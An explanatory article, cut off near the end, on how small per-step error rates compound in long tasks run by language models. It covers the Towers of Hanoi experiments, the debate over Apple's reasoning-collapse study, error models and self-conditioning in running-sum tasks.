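# Million-step tasks run by language models: error rates, decomposition and voting at each step

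## Why does a small error rate per step matter in a long task?

Companies and researchers now use large language models for procedures with many steps, such as booking a trip, repairing software or processing a pile of forms. In many of these procedures, each step builds on the result of the one before it, so a single mistake can spoil the rest. A model that gets 99 out of 100 steps right would complete a thousand-step procedure without a mistake only about once in 23,000 attempts, if its mistakes occur at random.

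In 2025, several research groups measured how many steps of a simple, known procedure models could follow before making an error, and most models failed within tens to a few thousand steps. That November, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that their system, MAKER, had solved a puzzle in 1,048,575 moves without an error. Elementary probability explains much of the early failure and shows how reliable each step must be in a million-step run.

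### Model calls, sampling and temperature

In a model call, a person or program sends text to a model, and the model returns text. The context is all the text the model can use during that call. It contains the instructions, any earlier material the caller included, and whatever the model has written of its answer so far. By itself, a model keeps nothing from one call to the next. If step 500 depends on where things stood after step 499 (the state of the task), that state has to be in the context, either because the model wrote out the earlier steps in the same call or because the caller supplied it.

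The model writes its answer in tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every next token, it computes a probability for each entry in its vocabulary, and the software then draws one entry at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. If the model gives 60% to "peg 1" and 40% to "peg 2", the software draws in those proportions at temperature 1. At 0.5 the split becomes 69 to 31, and at 0.1 it becomes 98 to 2. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token. Meyerson and colleagues used 0 and 0.1 in their million-step run, while *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) mostly used 0.6 or 0.7 for a different task.

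Because a model's answers are sampled, it can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. The per-step error rate is the probability that the model gets one step wrong, where a step is the smallest part of the task that can be marked right or wrong. The success rate p is one minus the error rate. At temperature 0 the sampling is no longer random, and the error rate is the fraction of steps the model gets wrong.

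### Planning and execution

Sinha and colleagues define planning as deciding what steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying out those steps. In their example, a program that books flights might plan to check each flight's times, baggage allowance and reviews, then apply any discounts, then choose by price and travel time. Execution is looking up and combining the information as the plan requires.

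When a model fails a long task, it is hard to tell from the final answer alone whether it lacked a workable plan or had a good one and slipped while following it. Researchers can separate the two by supplying the plan, as Sinha and colleagues and Meyerson and colleagues did, so that any remaining errors are errors of execution. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long puzzle-like tasks, describes failures from accumulated slips even where the plan is trivial or the prompt spells it out. A language model isn't guaranteed to get more reliable as it repeats a routine, whereas people usually do with practice, which is why they tend to think of execution as the easy part.

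### How errors compound

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before. It gets two steps in a row right with probability p × p, and s steps in a row with probability p^s. To find the number of steps H at which the chance of an error-free run has fallen to some target level, set p^H equal to the target and take logarithms of both sides:

H = ln(target) / ln(p)

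H is the horizon length, usually set at the number of steps a model has a 50% chance of completing without error. When the success rate per step, p, is close to one, ln(p) is very nearly minus the error rate, so the 50% horizon is about 0.693 divided by the error rate.

| Success rate per step | 50% horizon (steps) | 80% horizon (steps) | Chance of 1,000 steps without error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 2 | practically zero |
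| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 37% |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 90% |

Meyerson and colleagues write that a system with a 1% error rate should fail after about 100 steps, which is the average step at which the first error comes. The table gives 69 because half of all runs have failed by that step. The average is higher because a minority of runs last much longer.

A model has an even chance of completing 1,048,575 steps without an error if it errs about once in 1.5 million steps, and a 95% chance if it errs about once in 20 million. A model that errs once in a thousand steps, which would be an excellent result on an ordinary test, would make about a thousand errors over the same task. Its chance of making none is less than 1 in 10⁴⁵⁵.

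By the same formula, a small gain in accuracy can greatly lengthen the horizon. Raising the success rate from 0.80 to 0.90 lengthens the 50% horizon from about 3 steps to about 7. Raising it from 0.99 to 0.999, a gain of less than one percentage point, lengthens the horizon from 69 steps to 693. On a test of 100 one-step questions, a model with a 0.99 success rate gets full marks 37% of the time and one with a 0.999 success rate 90% of the time, so a single test may well show no difference between them. Sinha and colleagues conclude that short tests can give an illusion of slowing progress. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, so a model that improves from 0.99 to 0.995 and then to 0.9975 doubles its horizon each time, even though the second gain in accuracy is smaller.

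This sensitivity also makes horizons computed from short trials imprecise. If a model makes one error in a thousand trial steps, the usual 95% interval for its error rate runs from about 0.0025% to 0.56%, which corresponds to horizons from about 27,000 steps down to about 125.

### What the formula assumes

The formula rests on two assumptions. The first is that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. The second is that the model never corrects itself, so one error ends the run. Sinha and colleagues state both assumptions and call the analysis illustrative. In their experiments, error rates change during a task.

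The share of runs that finish without an error depends on whether errors are independent, as well as on the error rate per step. With a success rate of 0.99 on each of 100 steps, about 37 runs in 100 are error-free if the errors are independent. If instead one run in 100 goes wrong at every step and the other 99 never go wrong, the success rate per step is still 0.99, but 99 runs in 100 are error-free. If every run contains exactly one error, at a random step, the success rate per step is again 0.99, and no run is error-free. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats p^s, the success rate per step raised to the number of steps, only as a baseline, since dependence between errors can put the actual rate well above or below it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, also finds that real curves depart from this simple model in both directions.

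Wang and colleagues also use invented numbers to show how much self-correction could matter. In their model, an error-free run has a 3% chance of picking up an error at each step, and a run that carries an error has a 5% chance of failing for good at each step. If errors are never repaired, about one run in ten is still going after 100 steps. If each step brings a 25% chance of repair, about six in ten are. So p^s underestimates the chance of success for tasks in which people can easily undo mistakes. However, horizon length counts only runs without any error, so repairing an error later does not increase it.

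The word "horizon" can also refer to human time instead of a number of steps. The research organisation METR defines a system's 50% horizon as the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a person needs for the task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, applied the compounding argument to METR's data. He proposed that a constant chance of failure per human minute explains the results, which would give each system a half-life like that of a radioactive isotope. At a constant rate, the 50% horizon is always about 3.1 times the 80% horizon, but METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports four to six times.

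Ord has since given up the hypothesis. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes his later view that failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on", but objects that METR's curves cannot establish this either, because a test suite mixes easy tasks with hard ones. If half the tasks have a constant error rate of 10% per step and the other half 0.1%, the average error rate on the first step is about 5%. By the fifty-first step, nearly all runs on the hard tasks have failed, and the average among the remaining runs is about 0.15%. The rate appears to fall thirtyfold, although it never changed on any task. Zhao shows that repeated runs of the same tasks can help separate the two explanations, but learning how failure develops within a task requires observing the same task at several lengths.

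### Towers of Hanoi

The Towers of Hanoi puzzle offers the same task at almost any length. It has three pegs and D disks of different sizes, which start in a stack on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player has to bring the whole stack to the third peg. Each move transfers the top disk of one peg to another peg, and no disk may ever lie on a smaller one.

The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves. Before the largest disk can move, the D − 1 disks above it have to go to the middle peg. Then the largest disk moves once, and the others move back on top of it. Each added disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. Three disks need 7 moves, ten need 1,023 and twenty need 1,048,575.

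Two rules produce the shortest solution for any even number of disks. The disks are numbered from 1, the smallest, and the pegs are numbered 0, 1 and 2.

1. If the previous move did not move disk 1 (or there was no previous move), move disk 1 one peg clockwise: from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, or from 2 to 0.
2. If the previous move did move disk 1, make the only legal move that leaves disk 1 where it is.

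Only one legal move doesn't involve disk 1, because disk 1 blocks the peg it sits on. If one of the other two pegs is empty, the top disk on the other moves there. Otherwise, the smaller of the two top disks moves onto the larger. With an odd number of disks, moving disk 1 clockwise would take the stack to the middle peg, so disk 1 has to move counterclockwise.

With four disks the two rules give the following fifteen moves. Each peg lists its disks from bottom to top.

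| Move | Disk | From → to | Peg 0 | Peg 1 | Peg 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | – | – | 4 3 2 1 | – | – |
| 1 | 1 | 0 → 1 | 4 3 2 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 2 | 0 → 2 | 4 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 → 2 | 4 3 | – | 2 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 → 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 → 0 | 4 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 → 1 | 4 1 | 3 2 | – |
| 7 | 1 | 0 → 1 | 4 | 3 2 1 | – |
| 8 | 4 | 0 → 2 | – | 3 2 1 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 → 2 | – | 3 2 | 4 1 |
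| 10 | 2 | 1 → 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 2 → 0 | 2 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 12 | 3 | 1 → 2 | 2 1 | – | 4 3 |
| 13 | 1 | 0 → 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 3 |
| 14 | 2 | 0 → 2 | – | 1 | 4 3 2 |
| 15 | 1 | 1 → 2 | – | – | 4 3 2 1 |

To find any move in the table, a player needs only the two rules, the row above and which disk moved last. No move requires planning ahead, and move 700,000 of a twenty-disk game is in principle no harder than move 7 of this one. An experimenter can make the task longer by adding disks, and the work at each step stays nearly the same apart from a longer list of disks to read and copy. A short program can compute the correct move for every position in advance, so the experimenter can check each answer automatically and find the first error in a run.

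Meyerson and colleagues respond to two objections to using the puzzle as a test. The first is that nobody needs a language model for it, since a few lines of code can solve it. They agree, but say they want to know how far a model's reliability extends, and a task with known answers is convenient for that. The second is that requiring zero errors is too strict, because many real tasks can succeed despite a few mistakes. They reply that some safety-critical work cannot, and that a strict standard reveals rare kinds of error that a lenient one would hide. Both replies seem reasonable for a study of execution, but they do not show that other long tasks can be divided into steps as uniform and as easy to check as the puzzle's.

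## Why do reasoning models fail at Towers of Hanoi with many disks?

Five months before Meyerson and colleagues reported their million correct moves, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) used the same puzzle in *The Illusion of Thinking* to find out where reasoning models fail. These are language models trained to write out a long chain of working before they answer. Their accuracy fell to almost zero once a puzzle passed a certain size, and the researchers concluded that such models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities". Critics replied the same month that the experiment had measured something other than problem-solving ability.

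A model can score zero because it has no plan, because it makes a mistake while following one, or because it reaches its output limit before finishing. Much of the dispute is about which of these happened.

### The Apple experiments

The researchers used four puzzles that they could enlarge while keeping the rules fixed. Besides Towers of Hanoi, they chose:

- Checkers Jumping, in which N red and N blue checkers face each other in a row with one gap between them. They have to swap sides by sliding forward or by jumping over one checker of the other colour. The shortest solution takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves.
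- River Crossing, in which N actors and their N agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
- Blocks World, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order, moving one top block at a time.

Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and compared the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with its standard counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. They also measured the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller model derived from R1. Each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times at temperature 1. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

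In every attempt, a single model call had to write out all the steps. The prompt gave the rules and a solved three-disk example, and required a list of moves, each giving the disk, the peg it leaves and the peg it goes to. This list doesn't record where the disks are after each move, so unless the model writes the positions down in its working, it has to infer them from the moves so far. A simulator then ran the moves. It accepted any legal route to the goal, not only the shortest, but a single illegal move failed the whole attempt.

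Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking was nearly perfect at five disks, which take 31 moves. The reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. R1 solved eight disks in 18.2% of attempts and collapsed at nine. The first wrong move usually came early, around move 40 or 50 with eight disks and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten. Claude sometimes failed earlier on a larger puzzle. It got past move 100 with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve.

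On small sizes of the four puzzles, the standard models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium sizes, and both kinds scored zero on large ones.

Shojaee and colleagues also counted the tokens that models used for reasoning. The count rose with puzzle size until about the point where accuracy collapsed, then fell, even though most runs were below their token limit. The fall was clearest in o3-mini and mildest in Claude. The researchers took this as a sign that reasoning models cannot keep increasing their effort as problems get harder.

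They then put a solution method into the prompt for Towers of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping. This should have helped if the models had failed because they lacked a plan, but accuracy barely changed and still collapsed at roughly the same puzzle sizes. They concluded that the models have trouble following logical steps as well as finding them.

The two supplied methods save very different amounts of work. For Towers of Hanoi, the prompt contained a short recursive program, one that calls itself to move each smaller stack. A model that follows it correctly has nothing left to plan. However, following it by hand with ten disks requires keeping track of up to ten unfinished calls, which the two-rule method in the previous section avoids. For Checkers Jumping, the prompt contained a search that tries each possible move and backtracks from dead ends. A model that follows it still has to find the solution,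 so the lack of improvement on that puzzle is weak evidence about execution.

### Did the models run out of room?

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the collapse came from the design of the experiment. The comment credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. One of its objections is that the longer solutions don't fit within the 64,000-token limit. At about ten tokens per move, a complete list of moves takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, so a failure at 13 disks would show nothing about reasoning.

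Shojaee and colleagues accepted the point for large puzzles, and their revised paper leaves out puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the models were already failing at eight disks, where the list of moves takes about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the allowance.

An earlier version of the comment put the limit at six or seven disks, which would have matched the collapse, but it assumed that a model writes out the whole list again for every move it considers. Commenters objected that models do not do this, and Lawsen corrected the calculation and acknowledged that the collapse comes well before the corrected limit. Lawsen now argues that models cut their answers short although they have room to continue, citing an output posted on Twitter in which a model broke off with the words "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

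If a model stops early, its list of moves is incomplete, but the moves in it can all be legal. Stopping early therefore does not explain the wrong moves that Shojaee and colleagues found about a sixth of the way through the eight-disk solution, though it may explain some failures on larger puzzles.

The commenters had noticed that on large puzzles, models skip the intermediate positions and go straight to the final list of moves. This may also help explain the fall in working, since skipping positions uses fewer tokens. It also leaves the model with no written record of where the disks are, which would make errors more likely and could be why Claude went wrong sooner with twelve disks than with ten. The same token counts are compatible with the Apple researchers' interpretation that the models reach a limit on effort.

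### The unsolvable river crossings

Lawsen also pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. The Apple researchers had included such cases and marked the models wrong for not solving them. They removed these cases from the revised paper, and replied that most models had already collapsed at three pairs. The three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves, and the first error could come as early as move 4.

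In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable river-crossing puzzles, with ten attempts at each. The model had little trouble when the boat held two, as in Apple's 11-move puzzle. When the boat held four, it reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, where very few sequences of moves work. The failure at 11 moves therefore probably reflects the particular models Apple tested, and other reasoning models from the same year may not have shared it.

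The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds because nearly all the crossings are alike. With a boat for four, one pair can stay aboard and ferry the others across one pair at a time, which takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs. Still, the number of moves alone doesn't explain why a model that can write almost 200 correct moves in that puzzle fails within 255 moves of Towers of Hanoi. Each move in Towers of Hanoi depends on where the disks lie, while each crossing depends only on which pair is next in line.

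### Writing a program instead of the moves

Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of the moves themselves. Lawsen reports "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens. Listing all 32,767 moves would take about 330,000 tokens. Lawsen gives no success counts and notes that the budget allowed too few trials for firm statistics.

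Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan made a related objection in June 2025, in a comment subtitled *Reframing the Reasoning Cliff as an Agentic Gap*. They attributed the collapse to the models' lack of tools, such as the ability to run code.

Shojaee and colleagues replied that programs for these puzzles are standard and probably appear in the models' training data, so a model that reproduces one has not shown that it can work through the problem. They compared the objection to a student complaining that software could do the integrals in a math exam. They also doubted that a model that cannot reliably follow a sequence of steps could coordinate several tools on a harder task.

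The program-writing result is consistent with Apple's test with the supplied algorithm. A model that can write the program but not the list of moves has a correct method and fails to carry it out by hand. Lawsen calls the missing ability "typing", while Shojaee and colleagues count it as part of reasoning. They disagree mostly about what the word "reasoning" covers. A user who can run the program doesn't need the list, but many long tasks have no standard program, and for those the model's ability to carry out steps matters more.

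### Solving the puzzle in parts

To test whether long answers cause the failures, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fixed number of moves at a time. Each new prompt started from the position the last batch had reached. They made ten attempts at each size from three to ten disks, and the model still failed consistently from about eight disks on.

In a second arrangement, two copies of the model took turns, each proposing the next few moves. They did worse and began to struggle at four disks. In most trials the pair made no illegal moves but went back and forth between the same positions without reaching the goal. That looks like a failure to plan a route to the solution.

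The researchers concluded that output limits cannot be the whole explanation. Their result supports this, but it does not show that the models lack a method. A 255-move solution still has 255 moves when it is divided into batches, so if the error rate per move stays the same, the chance of finishing without an error does too. Smaller batches help only if they make each move more reliable, which depends on what the prompt includes about the rules and the current state. Meyerson and colleagues later used the smallest possible batches, with one move per call.

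### What does the temperature-0 test exclude?

Shojaee and colleagues concluded that random sampling is not the main cause of the collapse and may delay it slightly. Some critics had blamed sampling because a model that draws thousands of tokens at random will eventually draw a bad one, and a longer solution gives it more chances. To test this, the researchers ran DeepSeek-R1 again at temperature 0, which removes the random draw. R1 then collapsed at eight disks in Towers of Hanoi, where it had scored 18.2% with sampling, and at four blocks in Blocks World, where it had scored 44.1%.

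The comparison at eight disks rests on little evidence. The puzzle has only one starting position, so at temperature 0 a model should give essentially the same answer every time, and 25 attempts provide about as much information as one. A single failure is unsurprising for a model that succeeds in fewer than one attempt in five. The 18.2% is also imprecise. No whole number of successes out of 25 gives that figure, so the number of usable attempts must have been different. If it was four successes in 22, the 95% interval would run from about 5% to 40%.

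Even a much larger test of this kind would rule out only sampling noise as the cause. At temperature 0, a model can still rank a wrong token highest, and it will then repeat the mistake whenever it is given the same text. This could happen at any of hundreds of points in a 255-move solution. The compounding formula from the previous section applies whenever each step has some chance of error, whether the error comes from a random draw or from a fixed flaw in the model that only some positions expose.

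A constant error rate would in fact produce something very like Apple's collapse. To complete 255 moves 18.2% of the time, a model has to make about one error in 150 moves, or 0.67% per move. At that rate, its chances at other sizes would be:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 81% |
| 6 | 63 | 66% |
| 7 | 127 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% |

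This imaginary model is exactly as accurate on each move at nine disks as it was at five. Its score drops steeply because every added disk doubles the number of moves, so a graph of score against number of disks would show a sudden drop. With a 3% chance of success, 25 attempts would all fail more than 40% of the time.

Some of Apple's findings fit a constant error rate less easily. If every move carried the same risk, the first error would come at about the same move regardless of the number of disks, yet Claude failed earlier with twelve disks than with ten. Chance may explain part of this difference, since even when the first error comes at move 100 on average, about 39% of runs fail by move 50. The formula also does not account for the shorter reasoning near the collapse, because it describes only how often errors occur.

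Shojaee and colleagues also cite the short puzzles as evidence. Models failed at River Crossing with 11 moves and at Checkers Jumping with 24, which leaves few steps for slips to accumulate. Something other than length can therefore make a model fail. In River Crossing, the model has to find a safe sequence and check every group of people on both banks and in the boat, and the prompt doesn't give it a method. The model may be failing to plan, or its error rate per step may be many times higher than in Towers of Hanoi. Neither explanation establishes why a model that already has the procedure for Towers of Hanoi goes wrong at move 40.

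### A two-parameter model of errors

*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) proposes a mechanism for slips of this kind and derives a curve from it. To produce each token, a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, takes a weighted average of information from the earlier text, an operation called attention. In a task such as Towers of Hanoi, only a few earlier tokens matter at any step, and they should get nearly all the weight. The paper assumes that the weights are always slightly off, so irrelevant tokens also contribute a little, and these contributions add up as the text grows.

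The network ends each step by turning its internal result, a list of numbers called a vector, into one token. In the paper's simplified network, it picks the token whose vector is closest to the result. A small error doesn't change the token, because the correct one is still closest, but an error above a certain threshold produces a wrong token. On this account, inaccuracy accumulates inside the network, and the written moves can be perfect until the error crosses that threshold. The argument doesn't depend on temperature, because the inaccuracy is present before the software draws a token. Apple's temperature-0 test therefore could not have ruled out this kind of accumulation.

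To get from the mechanism to a formula, Raju and Netrapalli consider the largest error that occurs anywhere in a run. They assume that it has q independent components, each following a bell curve centred on zero, and that the typical size of each component grows in proportion to the length c of the task. The accuracy a, meaning the chance that the whole output is correct, is then

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

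where Γ is the gamma function and γ is the lower incomplete gamma function. In plainer terms, a is the probability that the sum of q squared draws from a standard bell curve stays below q/(rc²). The parameter r measures how noisy the network is on the task. The authors interpret q as the number of directions in which an error can plausibly go, roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one.

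They tested the formula on eight repetitive tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using about 200,000 prompts. For Towers of Hanoi, they always used ten disks and varied only how many of the first moves the model had to write. They labelled the disks in random order, so that disk 7 might be the second smallest, to prevent a model from reciting a memorised solution. The prompt also supplied a rule that requires no search. The model writes the move number in binary, and the position of the rightmost 1 determines which disk to move. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, with its rightmost 1 in the third place from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves, as in the four-disk table in the previous section. Each disk always goes round the pegs in the same direction, so the model also knows where to put it.

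Accuracy still collapsed as the number of requested moves grew. The formula fitted the results of all three models well, with q between 3.0 and 3.4. Based on the fitted values, the chance of an error-free list fell to 50% at about 130 moves for Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 69 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 37 for R1. The next table compares the curve for Gemini 2.5 Pro with the curve for a constant error rate that has the same 50% point.

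| Moves requested | Fitted two-parameter curve | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | practically 100% | 85% |
| 65 | 98% | 71% |
| 130 | 50% | 50% |
| 260 | 10% | 25% |
| 520 | 1% | 6% |

Raju and Netrapalli report that a constant, independent chance of error at each step does not fit their data well, so the simple formula p^s seems to be wrong in detail for single-pass generation. Their fitted curve stays flat for longer than this formula would give and then falls faster, because the risk of error seems to be very low at first and to grow with the length of the output. If their account is right, a model should make fewer errors when its context stays short.

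In Apple's experiment, adding disks increased both the number of moves and the number of disks to keep track of. This test separates the two by always using ten disks, a size at which the accuracy of the models Apple tested had collapsed. Gemini 2.5 Pro could still begin the puzzle with dozens of correct moves, so the number of disks did not by itself prevent it from choosing the right move.

R1 did much worse on this version than on Apple's, where it had sometimes completed 255 moves. The random labels remove any advantage from having seen the standard solution in training. But they also make the model look up the size of each disk, and the binary rule adds a conversion at every move. The two scores don't separate the effect of lost familiarity from the effect of this extra work.

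### How much can a good fit prove?

Raju and Netrapalli regard the fit as evidence that models fail because small errors accumulate, not because their reasoning fails. The Towers of Hanoi result partly supports this. When the prompt gives an explicit rule, the model doesn't have to find a plan, and its accuracy follows a smooth curve in the number of moves.

The fit is much weaker evidence about what happens inside the network. A curve with two adjustable parameters can follow many patterns that start near 100% and fall to zero, and other mechanisms could produce the same shape. For example, the paper assumes that inaccuracies from different parts of the text mostly push in the same direction, which makes the typical error grow in proportion to length. If the inaccuracies were independent, the error would grow with the square root of the length. Both assumptions fitted the data equally well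 on average. The paper uses the first because it gave values of q that were easier to interpret, and says the bell curve was chosen for simplicity.

The formula failed completely on one task. When Gemini 2.5 Pro added long numbers, its accuracy did not follow the curve. The researchers suspected that the model switches between methods depending on the length of the numbers, so they wrote a prompt that forced it to use a single method, and the results then fitted the curve. The explanation is sensible and they tested it, but they arrived at it only after the formula had failed.

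A prediction about something other than the shape of a curve would provide more persuasive evidence, and Raju and Netrapalli offer one. If models go wrong because they attend to irrelevant tokens, labelling each token should help them pick out the relevant ones. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash multiply numbers by first rewriting them as polynomials, so that every digit carried a label for its place. Flash then multiplied more accurately than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. The new prompt also changed the method of multiplication and told the model to check its conversions carefully, so the labels alone may not explain the improvement.

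### Tests of newer models

Every Towers of Hanoi score so far comes from models of early or mid-2025. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) reports tests of GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 and Qwen Plus, along with the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tests used nine kinds of puzzle, including Towers of Hanoi, River Crossing, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube, and a program checked every solution.

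They found the same general pattern as Apple. Models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy dropped abruptly, often by more than half, beyond a size that depended on the puzzle. Longer reasoning did not reliably help, and improvement on one puzzle did not necessarily carry over to others. Newer models therefore also fail beyond some size, but not necessarily at eight disks, as the models of early 2025 did. A limit measured on one generation of models is a poor predictor of the next generation's limit.

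Utsho and colleagues read the abruptness as a sign of brittle shortcuts. They hypothesize that a model with a genuine algorithm should get worse gradually as puzzles grow, while one that relies on pattern matching should collapse. Towers of Hanoi cannot test this hypothesis if puzzle size is measured in disks, because accuracy would also collapse for a model that follows the correct algorithm but makes occasional errors. With one error per thousand moves, such a model would solve nine disks 60% of the time and twelve disks 2% of the time. They give the formula for how these errors compound in their description of the puzzle and note that it leads to a sharp collapse. They also define the point of collapse as the size at which accuracy falls most steeply, and any curve that falls from high accuracy to low has such a point.

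To tell whether a model has lost the method or is accumulating small errors, a researcher has to give it the plan and measure its accuracy on individual steps at different points in a run. Sinha and colleagues did this with a task much simpler than Towers of Hanoi. The model only had to keep a running sum.

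## How many steps can a model carry out when it is given the plan?

In the running-sum task that Sinha and colleagues published in September 2025, the model gets a dictionary that pairs 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. The total starts at zero. In each turn (one message to the model and its reply), the researchers supply one or more words, and the model has to look up their numbers, add them to the total and report the new total. The words serve as the plan because they determine which numbers to look up and when. The dictionary stays in the context, so the model needs no outside knowledge.

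The table shows a run with one word per turn. The values come from the researchers' sample prompt, but the model's answers are invented and include an error in the second turn.

| Turn | Word | Value | Correct total | Model's answer | Update correct? | Error-free so far? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm | 88 | 88 | 88 | yes | yes |
| 2 | coach | −31 | 57 | 56 | no | no |
| 3 | doubt | −64 | −7 | −8 | yes | no |
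| 4 | cable | −32 | −39 | −40 | yes | no |

A step here is one lookup and one addition. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which the model updates the total correctly at a given step, even if it started from a wrong total. Turn accuracy is the same measure for a whole turn, which can contain several steps. In the example, turns 1, 3 and 4 count as correct. Task accuracy is the share of runs without any mistake up to a given point, so the example run fails from turn 2 onwards.

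### Accuracy by model size

The researchers tested seven models from two families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each model attempted 100 runs with one word per turn and had to answer without first writing out any working.

All but the two smallest models got the first step right nearly every time, but the task accuracy of Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven, fell below 50% within 15 turns. Turn accuracy fell as the runs went on. If it had stayed constant, an error rate of about 4.5% per turn would have been enough to bring task accuracy down to 50% by turn 15.

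Larger models carried out more steps, and the gains from size showed no sign of shrinking. The task requires no stored knowledge, so knowing more would not explain the gains. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models contain redundant internal circuits whose errors partly cancel, though they did not look inside the models to check. The trends were the same at temperature 0, so random sampling does not explain them.

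About a tenth of answers broke the required format. Qwen3-8B did so more often, because it would write "39 + 51 = 90" where only the total belonged. The researchers marked such answers wrong because the experiment did not allow models to show their working. They conclude that format was not the main cause of failure, but a tenth is large compared with error rates of a few per cent, so Qwen3-8B's score in particular may understate how well it kept track of the total.

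The researchers tested each part of a step separately to find which one causes errors. Models were nearly perfect at looking up a word and at adding two given numbers, even over many turns. Accuracy declined slowly when the model was given the numbers and only had to keep a running total, and much faster when it also had to look them up. Models therefore seem to have difficulty keeping track of the state while doing something else, and an estimate based on error rates for isolated lookups or additions would greatly overstate how many steps a model can complete.

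### Why does accuracy fall during a run?

As a run goes on, the context gets longer and contains more of the model's own mistakes. Either change could make the next answer worse. Sinha and colleagues call the second effect self-conditioning, where a model is more likely to make a mistake if its context already contains some of its own.

To separate the effect of context length from the effect of earlier errors, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured turn accuracy at turn 100. Every version had the same number of turns, so only the share of wrong answers differed. If every earlier answer is correct, any decline since turn 1 must come from the length of the context. Any further decline as the share of wrong answers rises must come from the errors.

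With a fully correct history, the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. Adding errors to the history lowered their accuracy further.

Larger models fixed only the drop in accuracy caused by a long history. When the history was correct, accuracy at turn 100 improved with model size, and the largest models tested (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all with more than 200 billion parameters and run without reasoning) were close to perfect. Their accuracy still fell steadily when the history contained errors.

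Sinha and colleagues propose that self-conditioning is a side effect of a useful ability. Training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, which is why a few solved examples in a prompt can show it what to do. A history of wrong totals works like further examples of the task, done wrong. Larger models are better at picking up patterns from their context, so if Sinha and colleagues are right, there is no reason to expect size alone to fix the problem.

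Self-conditioning cannot, however, explain Qwen3-32B's short horizon. Horizon length depends only on when the first mistake occurs, and until then the history contains no mistakes to condition on. The first mistake must come from the difficulty of the step itself or the length of the context. Self-conditioning matters in tasks where work continues after an error and a person or program might still repair it.

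Many tasks for AI agents (models that act through software) are of this kind. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs that other researchers had annotated on three agent benchmarks. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in 48% of the failures on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world), 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 20% on GAIA (questions that require tools). In one run, an agent kept rewording a search and paging through irrelevant results. The researchers warn that judging individual steps is subjective. An agent may also repeat a bad action because it cannot find a better one, and the record would look much the same.

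*Pigeonholing* (2026) found a related effect in a different task. It gave seven open-weight models multiple-choice science questions after wrong answers had already appeared in the conversation. More than 75% of the models' wrong choices repeated one of those answers. Such copying can't explain the running-sum result, because each turn of that task requires a new total, but both results are consistent with a broader tendency to follow whatever the context contains.

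### What reduces self-conditioning?

Reasoning removed the effect in the models that Sinha and colleagues tested. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong.

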